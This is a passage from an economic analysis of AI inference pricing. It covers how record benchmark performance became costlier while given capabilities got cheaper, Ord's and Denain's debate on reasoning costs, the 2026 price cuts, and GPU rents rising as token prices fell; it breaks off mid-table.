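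| Share of the AI improvement counted | Published estimate | With full weight on software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 74% |
| A quarter | 22% | 31% |
| Half | 1% | 2% |

The columns differ because the published estimates subtract the contribution of blank media without giving its 30% weight to software, which is equivalent to assuming that prices for that 30% didn't change. The national accounts category contains no blank media, so software should probably have the full weight. In that case, removing blank media doesn't lower the measured rise, because software prices rose slightly faster. Any overstatement of inflation would then come only from the quality adjustment.

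That adjustment is very uncertain. Raising the share from a quarter to a half turns a rapid price rise into almost no rise, and Barbarino and colleagues offer the two shares as illustrations, not estimates. The 39.4% figure also depends on how the scores are expressed. A model that goes from 80% to 90% on a test gives 12.5% more correct answers but makes half as many errors, and neither figure measures how much more a spreadsheet user would pay for it.

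In Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026), the economists Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose that the agencies experiment with using benchmark scores, reliability measures and user satisfaction ratings to adjust software prices. They point out that companies often add AI to existing products without changing the price, so the improvement doesn't show up in the statistics. The proposal addresses a real gap, but Zhu's audit shows how much the result could depend on which benchmarks an agency picks. User ratings and reliability measures would need the same scrutiny, because an agency needs both evidence that a product got better and a monetary value for each improvement.

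The BEA has so far addressed the mismatch of products but not quality. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that the agency would replace the consumer software index with a composite of that index and producer price indices for game publishing and for hosting and other computing services. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) gave 30 September as the date of the change and called it technically sound but awkwardly timed, since inflation had been above target for about five years.

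International standards have the same gap. Coyle and Poquiz note in *Making AI Count* (2025) that the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring economies, treats AI as a separate kind of asset, but that statisticians still struggle to measure changes in its quality. Zhu recommends that any agency adjusting AI prices publish the range of results under different treatments of error, test the spacing of its capability scale and collect token counts every month. Without those counts, an agency could measure the price of a token at constant capability but not the price of finished work.

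## The rising cost of the best available performance

A buyer who always wants the best model needs a different price curve, one that follows the cost of whichever model holds the record:

1. For each date, find the highest score so far, and the model and effort setting that achieved it.
2. Enter the cost per question at that setting, using that date's prices.
3. Add a point whenever another model takes the record or the record-holder's price changes.
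4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost against time.

This curve can go up or down. Among the six fictitious models used earlier, three set records: 72% for 30 cents, 74% for 8 cents and 75% for 2 cents, so the cost of the record fell 15-fold in a year. But real record-holders have mostly become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between April 2024 and November 2025 the cost of the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock AIME. These estimates are based on only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests.

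A model can also set a new record by a tiny margin. If it beats the previous best by one point at 20 times the cost, the curve jumps 20-fold, even though the two models may be equally good. A second curve, for the cheapest model within about three points of the record, shows how much of the rise comes from such cases.

### Why the record can cost more while everything gets cheaper

The cost of the record depends on how much inference the new score takes and how much cheaper inference has become:

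growth in record cost = growth in inference used / fall in the price of inference

In the example from Gundlach and colleagues at the start, this is 100 / 10, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one did. The old score now costs a tenth of what it did.

Their regressions allow a rough estimate of how fast the cost of record performance rose on GPQA Diamond. The record rose by 1.00 logit a year, while models on the price-performance frontier gained 0.68 a year at constant cost. The remaining 0.32 would have to come from higher spending. A tenfold increase in cost was associated with a gain of 0.57 logits, so a gain of 0.32 requires spending to grow about 3.6-fold each year (10^(0.32/0.57)). That is near the bottom of the published range. The same calculation gives only 1.6-fold a year for the mock AIME and 1.4-fold for SWE-bench Verified, both below the range. At least one of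 the two methods must be imprecise, which is unsurprising with five record-holders per test.

### How much of the progress came from higher spending

Gundlach and colleagues predicted the logit of the score first from time alone, then from time and cost. If the yearly gain shrinks in the second regression, part of the progress came with higher spending. "Best-value" again means models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

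| Benchmark | Models | Number | Yearly gain, cost free to vary | Yearly gain, cost held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best-value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-holders | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best-value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 21 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-holders | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
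| Mock AIME | Best-value | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Mock AIME | All | 109 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| Mock AIME | Record-holders | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

For best-value models, holding cost constant removes 48% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, 19% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on the mock AIME. The results are similar when spending is capped. The best GPQA Diamond score available under a low cap levelled off while the overall record kept rising, but scores on the other two benchmarks improved at about the same pace under every cap.

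These regressions measure association, and expensive models differ from cheap ones in more than cost per question. They are often larger, and their developers may have trained them on better data. The 48% therefore does not measure what a buyer would gain by paying more for the same model.

Holding cost constant makes no difference to the results for record-holders on GPQA Diamond, but seven models are too few to show that spending had nothing to do with the records. The published standard errors, if they are ordinary ones, also imply a correlation of only about 0.5 between date and log cost among the seven. With seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a fifth of the time, so even the rise in the record's cost on GPQA Diamond is uncertain. On the mock AIME, the regression implies that costlier record-holders did worse for their date, but it estimates three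 coefficients from only five models.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that performance in mathematics and software improved with less extra spending because these areas benefited more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems. They reason that this training doesn't directly raise the cost of inference.

### Ord's argument that ability now costs more to use

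In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of much longer reasoning. In an early example, the training may have added only 1% to the cost of building the model, but it made the reasoning about 30 times as long, which multiplied the cost of using the model by the same factor. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question.

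Ord's numbers come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows AIME scores rising from about 20% to 80% as the model used 100 times as much computation to answer. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised scores only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much training.

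Developers could afford such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that by October 2025 they had increased the amount about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. The preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, concludes that most further gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, which will make each use much more expensive.

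A second essay looks for this increase in the cost of agents. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), starts from METR's time horizon. That is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. Ord divides the cost of such a task by its length:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / length of that task for a human

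If an agent's tasks become three times as long and cost three times as much, its hourly cost stays the same. If cost rose faster than task length, agents would become less competitive with people.

Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against cost to find the point on each model's curve with the lowest hourly cost, rather than relying on METR's total spending, because METR often keeps a model running long after extra tokens have stopped helping. These minimums ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, or about $525 for a task it would fail half the time.

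Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. That seems too strong, because the chart covers few models, Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date, and METR estimated the cost of the newer OpenAI models from the price of o1. Ord suspects that the true costs of these newer models, which make the trend look steep, could be several times lower.

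Dividing the budget by the time horizon may also overstate hourly costs. A model's time horizon depends on its success across tasks of many lengths, so raising the horizon to two hours can require a budget large enough for some four-hour tasks. Dividing that budget by two hours gives a higher figure than the model's typical cost for an hour of work.

### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, responded to both essays in February 2026. Denain accepts that extra inference often improves results more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning, and that newly trained models solve harder tasks largely by producing longer outputs, so the first users of a new capability pay a lot for each use. Denain disagrees with the essays about how long that high cost lasts.

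Ord's comparison covers only agents that were among the best available when they came out, so it doesn't show how the cost of the same abilities changes afterwards. Denain expects that cost to fall quickly as smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, as hardware and software improve, and as developers train models to reason more concisely. According to Ord's first essay, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which gives some support to Denain's expectation.

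Denain's main example is the pair of FrontierMath runs described earlier. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score of roughly 27% at about a third of the cost, using 5 million output tokens instead of 43 million. On a logarithmic scale, its higher price per token cancelled about half of the token savings.

From this and other evidence, Denain estimates the general decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If a complex job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, a tenfold annual decline would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A fivefold annual decline would take nearly three years to bring it to $500. Denain adds that the decline could slow if models below a certain size can't handle general agent work. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

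Denain doubts the 10,000-fold figure too. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and each chart has few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study of much smaller training runs, a newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. Developers had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of their training costs, so early results may not predict later ones well.

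Ord's case is stronger for the cost of a capability at launch, and Denain's is stronger for its cost a year or two later. Together they imply that the performance a fixed budget can buy falls further behind the best available over time. Suppose the launch cost of the best performance triples every year, while the cost of any given performance falls tenfold a year. Each year's new capabilities would then take about six months longer after launch to reach a given price than the previous year's. The performance a fixed budget can buy would improve only about two thirds as fast as the best available. With an 18-fold rise and a fivefold fall, the least favourable rates in the MIT estimates, it would improve about a third as fast.

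### Record costs in late 2026

A record-cost curve for 2026 can't simply join Artificial Analysis' published costs per task, because those costs depend on the version of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives a cost of $1.67 per task on the version in use when the model launched in early September. Later versions raised the cost to $3.26 by the end of the month, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and to $6.24 on version 5 in late October, although neither the model nor its token prices had changed.

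Comparing each leader with another on the same version of the index avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 took the lead at the start of September and cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite a 75% cut in the price of cached input, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 led when version 5 came out and cost $10.04, 23% less than Fable 5.1 at $13.04. Fable 5.2 took the record in November at $26.54, 2.64 times the cost of Opus 5.5. Multiplying the three cost ratios (1.20, 0.77 and 2.64) gives a rise of about 2.4-fold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, most of it in the last step.

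The table shows version 5 results at each model's highest effort setting, except that the Fable 5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which uses version 5.0.1. The cost of GPT-6.2 Astra comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's.

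| Model | Reported or released | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27 October | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 October | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 October | 58 | $10.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 62 | about $4 |

Within three weeks, the cost of achieving the record score rose 2.6-fold, while the cost of scoring 57 fell more than 6-fold. Coming close to the record also became more expensive. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points below the leader for $1.27. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored three points below the new leader, Fable 5.2, for about $4. Fable 5.2 cost more than six times as much as Astra.

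The cost per task doubled from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 because the new model used more tokens, which is the pattern Ord predicted. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the mix of input and output tokens was similar, the new model must have used about two and a half times as many tokens for the cost per task to double.

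GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and scored two points higher. But OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so the cost per task was about the same. More concise reasoning, one of the improvements Denain cites, lowers a buyer's bill only if the developer doesn't raise its token price to match.

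On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score doesn't always come from the most expensive setting. ARC Prize published the total cost of each GPT-6 Astra run.

| Effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

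With more reasoning, the model solved the games in fewer moves, so it made fewer calls. The better scaffold raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting. The record cost far less than one would expect if more effort meant more spending.

An ARC contest with a cap on computing power gives some evidence of progress without higher spending. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, at 20 cents per task. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91% but doesn't give its cost. Entrants build their systems specifically for the contest, so the systems' costs are a poor guide to the price of general-purpose models.

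### What rising costs mean for independent testers

Reasoning models had already made testing expensive by early 2025. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run o1 on seven benchmarks and $109 to run GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. The o1 model produced eight times as many tokens, at about three times the cost per token. Altogether, Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, an average of $433 each, and around $2,400 on more than 80 other models, an average of at most $30 each.

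Testing Fable 5.2 costs several times as much as testing o1 did, though the tasks are harder. The model generated 275 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, which cost $11,000 at list prices. Its 28.3 billion input tokens would have added $5,660 even if all of them had qualified for the cached rate of 20 cents per million, bringing the total to nearly $17,000. In early 2025, a university group with $10,000 could have run the seven benchmarks three times on o1, or once on each of about 90 models as cheap as GPT-4o. That budget would not cover one run of Fable 5.2 on the current index.

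Testers can spend less by repeating tests less often or trying fewer effort settings, but both make price curves less accurate. Halving the random error in a score takes four times as many runs, which for Fable 5.2 would cost at least $67,000. The eight ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table above cost about $226,000 in total. If testers can afford to run an expensive model only at its highest effort setting, the curve will miss any cheaper setting that would have reached the same threshold.

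Spending limits can also exclude record-setting models from the data. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* is supposed to show only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That rule would exclude every GPT-6 Astra run in the table, but ARC Prize published those results anyway. If a curve tracking the cost of record-setting runs included only those under the limit, it could never rise above $10,000, however expensive the best models became.

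As costs rise, fewer outsiders can afford to check the scores that developers publish for their own models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant over the period they studied, but that testing some models cost thousands of dollars. They note that testing has shifted towards private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which can pay for it but don't publish all their cost data or historical prices. They want evaluators to report the resources each test used along with the score. Rising costs also affect developers, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks. If each attempt becomes more expensive, developers can try fewer changes for the same money.

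## Why prices fall: hardware, software and competition

The price of a finished task is the product of four quantities:

price per task = tokens per task × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

The price of a task is the product of the number of tokens it uses, the computation per token, the cost per unit of computation and the markup, which is the price divided by the provider's cost of serving. Better hardware lowers the cost per unit of computation, better software lowers the number of tokens and the computation per token, and competition lowers the markup. Because these factors multiply, modest changes in all four produce a large fall in price. If tokens per task fall by 20%, computation per token by 50%, the cost per unit of computation by 20% and the markup from 2 to 1.5, the price of a task falls by 76%.

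### How each cause works

Newer chips do more calculations for each dollar spent on buying and powering them. A provider that rents its chips gains from this only if the rent for a given amount of computation falls too. Providers can also get more from the chips they have by keeping them busy, for example by sending each request to a machine with spare capacity.

Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses, so a model with half the parameters needs about half the computation. Better training lets small models match the scores of older, larger ones. One common method is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one.

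A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by sending each token through only a few of its sub-networks. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token does about as much computation as an ordinary "dense" model with 50 billion, although the chips still have to hold all trillion parameters in memory. Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and found that mixture-of-experts models were mostly the best value at moderate and high cost. Dense models were the best value at the lowest scores but levelled off at around 60%. The mixture-of-experts models were newer, so other improvements may explain part of their lead.

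A chip that generates text often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them. Using fewer bits per parameter reduces the amount of data it has to fetch. A hundred billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, though too few bits make the model less accurate. Batching lets the chip read each parameter once and use it for many customers' requests. Larger batches make each customer wait longer, which is one reason fast service costs more.

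Speculative decoding also gets more tokens from each pass through the parameters. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in parallel. When the main model accepts the proposals, one pass produces several tokens instead of one.

The software around an agent can also save computation. OpenAI's agent software adds new material only at the end of the record and always lists its tools in the same order, because a change near the beginning would prevent the model from reusing the stored computation for everything after it. The software also limits each tool's output to 10,000 tokens by default. OpenAI trains the models to work through tasks more directly, which reduces the number of tokens.

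A provider can cut prices by lowering its markup, even if its costs stay the same. It can even sell below cost to win customers and cover the loss with money from investors or other products. Competition also affects how much of a cost saving reaches the buyer, since a company without rivals could keep most of it as profit. A single price cut can therefore result from both a technical improvement that lowered costs and competition that pushed the provider to pass on the saving.

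### Splitting the decline into parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of hardware, software and competition from April 2024 to November 2025. They expected open-weight prices to stay close to cost, so they attributed the price trend for open models to technical progress alone. They divided that trend by the rate of hardware progress to estimate the contribution of software, which they defined broadly to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. They interpreted any faster decline in closed-model prices as the effect of competition on margins.

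The table shows the calculation for best-value models as annual factors. The study describes dividing the rate for closed models by the rate for open models, but its tables give rates only for open models and for all models. The competition row therefore uses the rate for all models in place of the rate for closed models.

| Step | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
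| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (all models / open-weight models) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware, as applied in the study | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Software, as published | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware, according to its source | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Software, recalculated | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues made a small error in the hardware step. They multiplied the open-weight rate by 0.7 because they took the cost of a given amount of computing to fall by 30% a year. But they cite a 2024 Epoch AI article titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. If a dollar buys 30% more computing, the cost of a given amount falls by only 23%, so they should have divided by 1.3. This correction raises the estimate for software from about 3.2-fold to about 3.5-fold a year.

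With that correction, software accounts for about three quarters of the decline on GPQA Diamond, measured in logs, and about half on the mock AIME. Competition accounts for 9% on the science test and 37% on the mathematics test. There is no obvious reason why competition would matter four times as much for mathematics, since the same companies sell the same models for both.

The difference may be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% intervals are nearly the same, at 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2 to 9.6 for open ones. If the samples were independent, the competition factor would have a rough 90% interval of 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 to 8.2 on the mock AIME. The samples share many models, which probably makes the true intervals narrower, but the data don't clearly show any effect of competition on either test. The software estimate is also imprecise. After the correction, its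 interval on GPQA Diamond is 1.7 to 7.4, so the error in the hardware step matters little by comparison.

The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, rather than only the best-value ones, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the hardware gain alone, so the same arithmetic would imply that software had become slightly less efficient. The competition factor would rise from 1.15 to 3.1. These results are hard to believe as descriptions of technical progress, but they show that the method can rank the causes in almost any order.

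The method also assumes that open and closed models improve at the same technical rate. Developers of open models can train them on the output of closed models and copy published methods. If open models were catching up in this way, their trend would overstate technical progress in the whole market, and the calculation would understate competition. The calculation could also overstate competition if a closed developer cut prices because of better proprietary serving software, since those cuts would look like thinner margins.

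Hosts of open models can also cut their margins, and the calculation would count those cuts as software progress. The risk is greater because the study uses the cheapest host, which is the most likely to be selling at or below cost. Open-weight prices also depend on more than the computation. DeepSeek charges 15 cents per million input tokens for its V4.1 Flash model at off-peak hours and 30 cents at peak hours (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The model does the same calculations at any hour, so the higher price presumably reflects a shortage of chips when demand is high.

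More direct evidence of competition comes from models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond. The price of closed models in that band dropped suddenly, but the price of open ones did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that increased competition caused the drop. A technical advance at one closed developer could produce the same pattern, but only if open developers couldn't quickly copy it.

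### Comparing the software estimate with other evidence

Gundlach and colleagues cite *Intelligence per Watt*, a 2025 study of models that run on local devices, as support for their software estimate. They report that it found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant, close to their own figure of about 3 a year. But the 3.1-fold gain covers two years, from 2023 to 2025. That is about 1.8-fold a year, less than half the rate of their software estimate on a log scale. In their conclusion, they compare the energy study with a much slower decline, the 1.7-fold annual fall in the price of the lowest GPQA Diamond scores, and this is a better match.

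The energy study also measures energy use rather than cost. A provider pays for a chip even when it isn't drawing full power, so keeping chips busier can cut the cost of serving much faster than it cuts energy use. Small models on personal devices also gain little from batching, because they usually serve one person at a time. Both rates could be right, but one can't be used to confirm the other.

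Other estimates of software progress disagree even more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could speed up AI research without more computing power or human researchers. The answer depends on how fast efficiency improves on a fixed set of tasks, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. In the model's simulations, knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

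### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly between July and September 2026. The table, based on Woolf's timeline, lists prices per million tokens.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna: input from $1 to $0.20, output from $6 to $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra: 20% cut, to $2 and $12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Sonnet 5: planned rise from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 cancelled |
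| 21 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, for three months |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1: cache reads at $0.25, compared with $1 for Fable 5 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10; GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Opus 5.5: input and output 20% cheaper than Opus 5, cache reads 60% cheaper |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol: cache reads at $0.10, compared with $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol |

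Both companies attribute price cuts to greater efficiency. OpenAI cut Luna's price the day after it published its account of GPT-5.6's efficiency, and presented the cut as passing the gains on to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the kernels, the programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. Its experiments on the draft model for speculative decoding made token generation over 15% more efficient.

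These gains are too small to explain the cut in Luna's price. Even if both applied fully to Luna, they would lower its cost by about 30% (0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70), enough to cut the input price from $1 to 70 cents, but OpenAI cut it to 20 cents. If these were the only savings, the new price covers the cost of serving only if the launch price was at least 3.5 times the cost at launch, or more if OpenAI had already made some of the gains by then. If the markup was smaller, OpenAI was selling Luna at a loss after the cut or had made larger savings than it disclosed. OpenAI reports that better load balancing greatly reduced costs, but gives no figure.

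The pattern of cuts also suggests that costs were not the only consideration. On the same day, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged, although it had described Sol's efficiency work in the most detail. Luna faced the cheapest rivals, including a small open-weight model that DeepSeek had launched in April at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output. Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that this cut came three weeks after launch, whereas price cuts often come months after, and also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models.

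Other prices suggest a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-6 Sol costs the same as Sonnet 5. Anthropic priced Opus 5.5's cache reads at 5% of the model's input price, and a week later OpenAI adopted the same ratio for GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf thinks the companies were reacting to each other but doubts that rivalry alone would lead to an 80% cut. The launches on 22 September are weaker evidence, because each company had probably set its prices before it saw the other's.

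The evidence that efficiency lowered prices is stronger for Opus 5.5. Woolf quotes Anthropic as saying that the model needs less computation to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that typical work costs 40% less than with Opus 5, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens. With the coding agent's mix of tokens used earlier, the price cuts alone would save 31%, so reaching 40% would require about 13% fewer tokens, or 25% fewer with no caching. Buyers of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most expensive model, could save even more by switching. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates the two models level on most work, and Opus 5.5's input and output tokens cost 60% less.

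OpenAI also credited better inference and caching for the low prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A spokesperson told Franzen that these prices were permanent, which makes a short-term promotion less likely but doesn't rule out thin margins. Some rivals' prices were openly promotional. Google planned to double the price of two Gemini Flash models on 1 January 2027, and LongCat-2.0 was on sale for less than half its standard price. Serving costs are unlikely to change that abruptly, so a price index that includes such offers partly tracks marketing decisions.

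### Token prices fell while chip rents rose

The market for computing power can be used to test whether hardware explains the fall in prices. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* stood at 65 cents per million tokens on 21 November 2026, 69% below its late-May peak of $2.07. It fell by nearly a fifth in the final week alone. Phillips reports that Ramp's index had fallen 48% by October from its February peak of $1.22. Woolf cites a 57% fall since April in data from Vercel, whose service routes requests to many models.

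By contrast, the cost of renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, rose over the year, as Phillips (2026) shows in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. An hour on Nvidia's H100 chip went from $3.85 to $4.50 (up 17%), and an hour on the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50 (up 21%).

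The level of rents is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that mid-October figure, from an index of actual transactions, with a median advertised price of $3.53, which was 29% higher. Rents also vary with contract length. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate rental indices for terms ranging from on-demand to five years, based on surveys of cloud companies and their customers and checked against transactions.

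Cheaper hardware therefore can't explain the fall in token prices during 2026. A provider that paid 17% more for its chips and halved its token price would need 2.3 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to keep the same markup, or 5.8 times as many if it cut the price by 80%. Large AI companies often have long contracts or their own chips, so a rise in on-demand rents may take time to affect their average costs. But higher rents immediately raise the cost of extra capacity and the income these companies give up by not renting out their chips.

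Phillips concludes that the cost of providing AI exceeds what companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing. Rising GPU rents and falling token prices alone don't show this, because a provider's revenue also depends on how many tokens each GPU produces. Suppose a GPU rents for $3.00 an hour and produces 3 million tokens in that time, which sell for $2.00 per million, so revenue is twice the rent. If the rent rises to $3.60 and the token price falls to 65 cents per million, the GPU has to produce about 11 million tokens an hour to keep that ratio. At 12 million, the provider earns slightly more per dollar of rent than before, while at 6 million its revenue barely covers the rent.

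Greater efficiency could even help cause the rise in chip rents. If cheaper tokens lead customers to use so many more that total demand for computation grows, providers will compete for the same chips. Chip rents can therefore rise even while software improves rapidly and providers are in a price war.

Part of the fall in the token indices may come from customers choosing cheaper models or caching more of their input, both of which lower these averages. Silicon Data's head of research told Phillips that customers were moving work from leading models to open-weight ones and that developers were also cutting prices.

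### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Three measurements would help distinguish the causes. The table shows the results we would expect if each cause acted alone and chip rents stayed constant.

| Explanation | Tokens per GPU-hour for the same model and workload | Markup on that model | Price index with fixed shares for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient serving | Rise | Stable | Falls |
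| Price war | Stable | Falls | Falls |
| Customers moving to cheaper models | Stable | Stable | Stable |

A new model that does the same work with less computation doesn't raise the old model's tokens per GPU-hour, so it needs a separate comparison. The best way is to compare the provider's cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to the same standard with each model.

Companies don't publish these figures, and their accounts are a poor substitute. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute costs fell in the third quarter of 2026, when it was also cutting prices. A price war could explain the fall, but so could the expensive short-term compute that Anthropic mainly blames. Useful accounts would separate the cost of serving paying customers from the costs of training and free use, and report it for each model. They would also state the price paid for computing power, so that outsiders could distinguish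 lower margins from higher compute rental prices.

Outsiders can measure the cost of serving an open-weight model by renting a GPU, running a fixed set of requests with the best available software and counting the tokens. If an H100 costs $3.10 an hour, Silicon Data's November figure, and generates 10 million tokens in that hour, the hardware cost is 31 cents per million. A host that charges 40 cents would be charging about 1.3 times its hardware cost, before other expenses. One that charges 20 cents would be losing money unless it had cheaper chips or better software. Repeating the test with the same model every few months would show how much of the fall in its price came from software and how much from hosts accepting less profit.

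## Who can use AI as prices fall, and how far ahead this can be forecast

A task that is too expensive today becomes affordable when its price falls to what the task is worth to the buyer. If the price falls at a constant log rate r, the wait in years is:

waiting time = ln(price today / affordable price) / r

Suppose a model can do a job for $1,000, but the job is worth only $50 to a buyer. The price has to fall 20-fold before the buyer will pay it. At the average decline that Roodman and Bye estimate, 13-fold a year, that takes 14 months, and after two years the job costs about $6. At Zhu's log rate of 0.51 a year, a fall of about 40% annually, the job costs $361 after two years and takes nearly six years to reach $50.

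The two forecasts differ 60-fold, but they don't describe the same purchase. Zhu's rate follows posted token prices averaged over the whole market, while the buyer of a finished job can switch to the cheapest model that does it. Applying 0.51 to the job also assumes that it takes the same number of tokens every year, and Zhu's own series for completed tasks does not establish a decline. The $361 is therefore a poor cautious estimate. A better one is $40, which comes from the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, a fivefold fall per year, because that range covers the cost of running a whole benchmark.

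The table shows the price of the $1,000 job under several assumptions.

| Assumption | After one year | After two years | Wait until $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capability: 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold | $27 | $3 | 10 months |
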